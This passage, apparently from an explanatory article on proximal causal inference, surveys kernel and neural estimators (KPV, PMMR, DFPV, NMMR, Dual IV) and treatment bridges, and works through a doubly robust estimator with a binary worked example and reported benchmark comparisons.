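Work on conditional moment restrictions has since returned to testing. Muandet, Jitkrittum and Kübler assumed that the analyst fits and tests the model on different data, and left the more common case, in which the same data are used for both, to future work. Li, Lu and Song (2026), in *Kernel Minimum Distance Estimation and Testing with Conditional Moment Restrictions*, cover that case with a single kernel V-statistic. Minimising it gives the estimate, and its minimum gives a test that accounts for the estimation. Such a test could detect that no function in a chosen class satisfies the bridge equation, but it could not establish that the proxies are valid, because invalid proxies can also produce an equation that has a solution.

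### Muandet's other causal estimators

Muandet had worked on causal effects before the proxy paper, under different assumptions about confounding.

| Method | What it estimates | Hidden confounding |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mean embeddings | The whole distribution of outcomes under a treatment | Ruled out |
| Dual IV, KIV and MMR-IV | The outcome as a function of the treatment | Allowed, given a valid instrument |
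| KPV and PMMR | The mean outcome at each treatment level | Allowed, given two valid proxies |

In *Counterfactual Mean Embeddings*, Muandet, Kanagawa and colleagues (2018) wanted to detect effects that an average hides. A drug that raises blood pressure by 10 points in half of patients and lowers it by 10 in the other half has an average effect of zero, but may still be dangerous. Their method learns the embedding of the outcome given the covariates among untreated people, then averages it over the covariates of the treated. The result represents the outcomes the treated would have had without treatment. The distance between two such embeddings measures the effect on the whole distribution.

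The method requires the recorded covariates to account for all confounding, so it would fail in the grade-retention example, where schools do not record willingness to learn. KPV has a similar averaging step, but it averages the bridge function, which can correct for the missing variable.

Muandet, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Dual Instrumental Variable Regression*, allow a hidden confounder but need an instrument. Their starting point is the identity

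½m² = maxᵤ (um − ½u²),

where the maximum is at u = m. Here m is the mean residual at given values of the outcome and the instrument. Squaring m directly would require an estimate of a conditional mean. On the right-hand side m appears only once and unsquared, so an ordinary average over the data can replace it. The price is a second unknown function, u, although with kernels the whole problem still has a closed-form solution.

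The same paper criticizes two-stage methods, including KIV, on the grounds that learning a whole conditional distribution in the first stage can be harder than the original problem, and that first-stage errors bias the second stage in small samples. Splitting the data reduces this bias but leaves less data for each stage. The criticism applies equally to KPV, which Muandet co-wrote two years later.

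The paper is less convincing when it suggests that Dual IV can do without completeness. Its theorem shows that the true function solves the optimisation problem, but does not rule out other solutions. For example, the theorem's assumptions can hold even if the instrument is unrelated to the treatment, yet Muandet and his co-authors note that no method can recover the function in that case.

### Neural versions of both estimators

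KPV and PMMR both use kernels that the analyst fixes in advance, apart from a few tuning parameters. These kernels often compare complex data such as images poorly, because two pictures of the same object can differ in almost every pixel. The first two successors to use neural networks each kept one of the two approaches and replaced the kernels with learned features.

In *Deep Proxy Causal Learning and its Application to Confounded Bandit Policy Evaluation*, Xu, Kanagawa and Gretton (2021) kept KPV's two stages in their method, DFPV. They tested it on two simulated problems, with 20 runs at each sample size. The first was to estimate the effect of ticket prices on sales when demand is hidden, with fuel prices as the treatment proxy and page views as the outcome proxy. In the second, the treatment was a 64 × 64 image of a heart and the confounder was its vertical position. DFPV had lower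 errors than KPV and PMMR throughout.

KPV and PMMR performed similarly in these tests, with KPV slightly ahead on larger samples. The tests therefore don't support the view that a first stage is a serious handicap. Xu and colleagues suggest that KPV may be ahead because it has more parameters, but this is doubtful, because they split the data evenly, which leaves KPV with only half as many free coefficients as PMMR after the first stage.

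They also used the bridge function h to evaluate decision rules. To predict the result of cutting every price by 30 per cent, the analyst evaluates h at each reduced price and the observed number of page views, then averages the values. DFPV again did better than the kernel methods.

*Deep Learning Methods for Proximal Inference via Maximum Moment Restriction* (Kompa, Kolokotrones and colleagues, 2022) keeps PMMR's loss and uses a neural network for h. The method, NMMR, has two variants. NMMR-V uses the same V-statistic as PMMR, and NMMR-U leaves out the terms that pair each record with itself.

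The ticket experiment compared estimated and true mean sales at 10 prices, using 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 records and 20 runs of each method. NMMR-U had the lowest mean squared error at every size, followed closely by NMMR-V. The curves from KPV and PMMR were highly biased, and neither method could handle 50,000 records. DFPV also had trouble with 10,000 or more records.

The ticket problem is a weak test of whether a method removes confounding. Kompa and colleagues found that ordinary linear regression of sales on price and page views also gave relatively unbiased curves, because of the way the simulation generates its data. The image problem is more informative. NMMR had the lowest error of the methods tested, while a network with the same architecture, trained only to predict the outcome, had the second-highest, so flexibility alone does not explain NMMR's success. KPV and PMMR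 improved little as the sample grew from 1,000 to 7,500.

The kernel methods KPV and PMMR did have one advantage, which was that they performed increasingly well as the proxies became noisier. Kompa and colleagues, who tested 72 noise settings, think this is because fixed kernels adapt less to the data. Noisy proxies are common in practice, so an analyst with a modest sample has reason to try the kernel estimators as well as a neural one.

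### Doing without the second proxy

Liyuan Xu and Arthur Gretton adapted both KPV and PMMR to a single proxy in *Kernel Single Proxy Control for Deterministic Confounding*, presented at the AISTATS conference in 2025. They assume that the treatment and the confounder determine the outcome exactly, with no further noise. The outcome can then take the place of Z, and the bridge equation becomes

E[h(a, W) | A=a, Y=y] = y.

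If A and U determine Y completely, Y itself meets the independence condition that the original method places on Z. In the binary example from the first section, suppose Y is exactly A + 2U. Treated people then have outcomes of 1 or 3, and W equals 1 for 20 per cent of those with outcome 1 and 80 per cent of those with outcome 3. The two equations give h(1,0) = 1/3 and h(1,1) = 11/3, the same values as with two proxies.

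The assumption is strong. Two children with equal willingness to learn and the same schooling will rarely get identical maths scores, and the argument fails if there is any such noise.

### Treatment bridges and doubly robust estimators

Another group of methods corrects for confounding by reweighting people. If U were on file, an analyst could give each treated person the weight 1/P(A=1 | U). People who were unlikely to get the treatment but did would count for more, and the weighted group would resemble the whole population. A *treatment bridge* q(a, z) imitates these weights using the treatment proxy. It satisfies

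E[q(a, Z) | A=a, W=w] = 1/P(A=a | W=w)

for every w. The function h is called the outcome bridge when both are in play. Kompa and colleagues credit Cui and colleagues with introducing the treatment bridge.

In the binary example, the equations for the treated are

(4/17) q(1,0) + (13/17) q(1,1) = 25/17

(1/2) q(1,0) + (1/2) q(1,1) = 25/8.

They give q(1,0) = 6.25 and q(1,1) = 0, so only treated people with z=0 receive any weight. These people make up 16 per cent of the population and have a mean outcome of 2, and 0.16 × 6.25 × 2 = 2, the correct mean under treatment. Among the untreated, only people with z=1 receive any weight, and their mean outcome is 1. The difference is again the true effect of 1.

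A *doubly robust* estimator combines the two bridges. Leaving out X, it computes

E[h(a, W)] + E[1(A=a) q(a, Z) (Y − h(a, W))],

where 1(A=a) equals 1 for people with treatment a and 0 for everyone else. The answer is correct if either bridge is correct, and the analyst does not need to know which. If h is right, its residuals average to zero at each value of Z, so the second term vanishes whatever the weights. If q is right, the second term cancels any error in h.

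If an analyst wrongly replaces h with the ordinary mean outcome given A and W, h alone gives an effect of 1.88 in the binary example. With the correct q, the second term adds −0.88 and restores the true effect of 1. If h is right but the analyst uses 1/P(A=a | Z) as the weights, the weights alone also give 1.88, but the combined estimate is still 1. With both mistakes, it is 1.65. The combined estimate therefore protects against an error in fitting one bridge, but not against invalid proxies, since both bridges rely on the same two measurements.

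Continuous treatments make this harder. Almost nobody has exactly the treatment level a, and the weights involve a probability density that is difficult to estimate. The doubly robust kernel estimators that Bozkurt, Zenati and colleagues published in 2025 avoid estimating it. They aim q at the ratio

r(w, a) = p(w)p(a)/p(w, a)

and fit it by least squares. Let g(w, a) be the mean of q given W=w and A=a. When one expands the squared error (r − g)², the only term that involves both functions is E[r(W, A)g(W, A)]. The denominator of r cancels the joint density in this expectation, which leaves the average of g over independent values of W and A. The analyst can calculate that average by pairing one person's W with another person's A, without ever estimating r. The remaining term in r does not depend on q and so does not affect the fit.

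In 2026, Bozkurt, Galashov and colleagues extended the doubly robust approach by replacing fixed kernel features with features learned by neural networks, much as DFPV had done for KPV.
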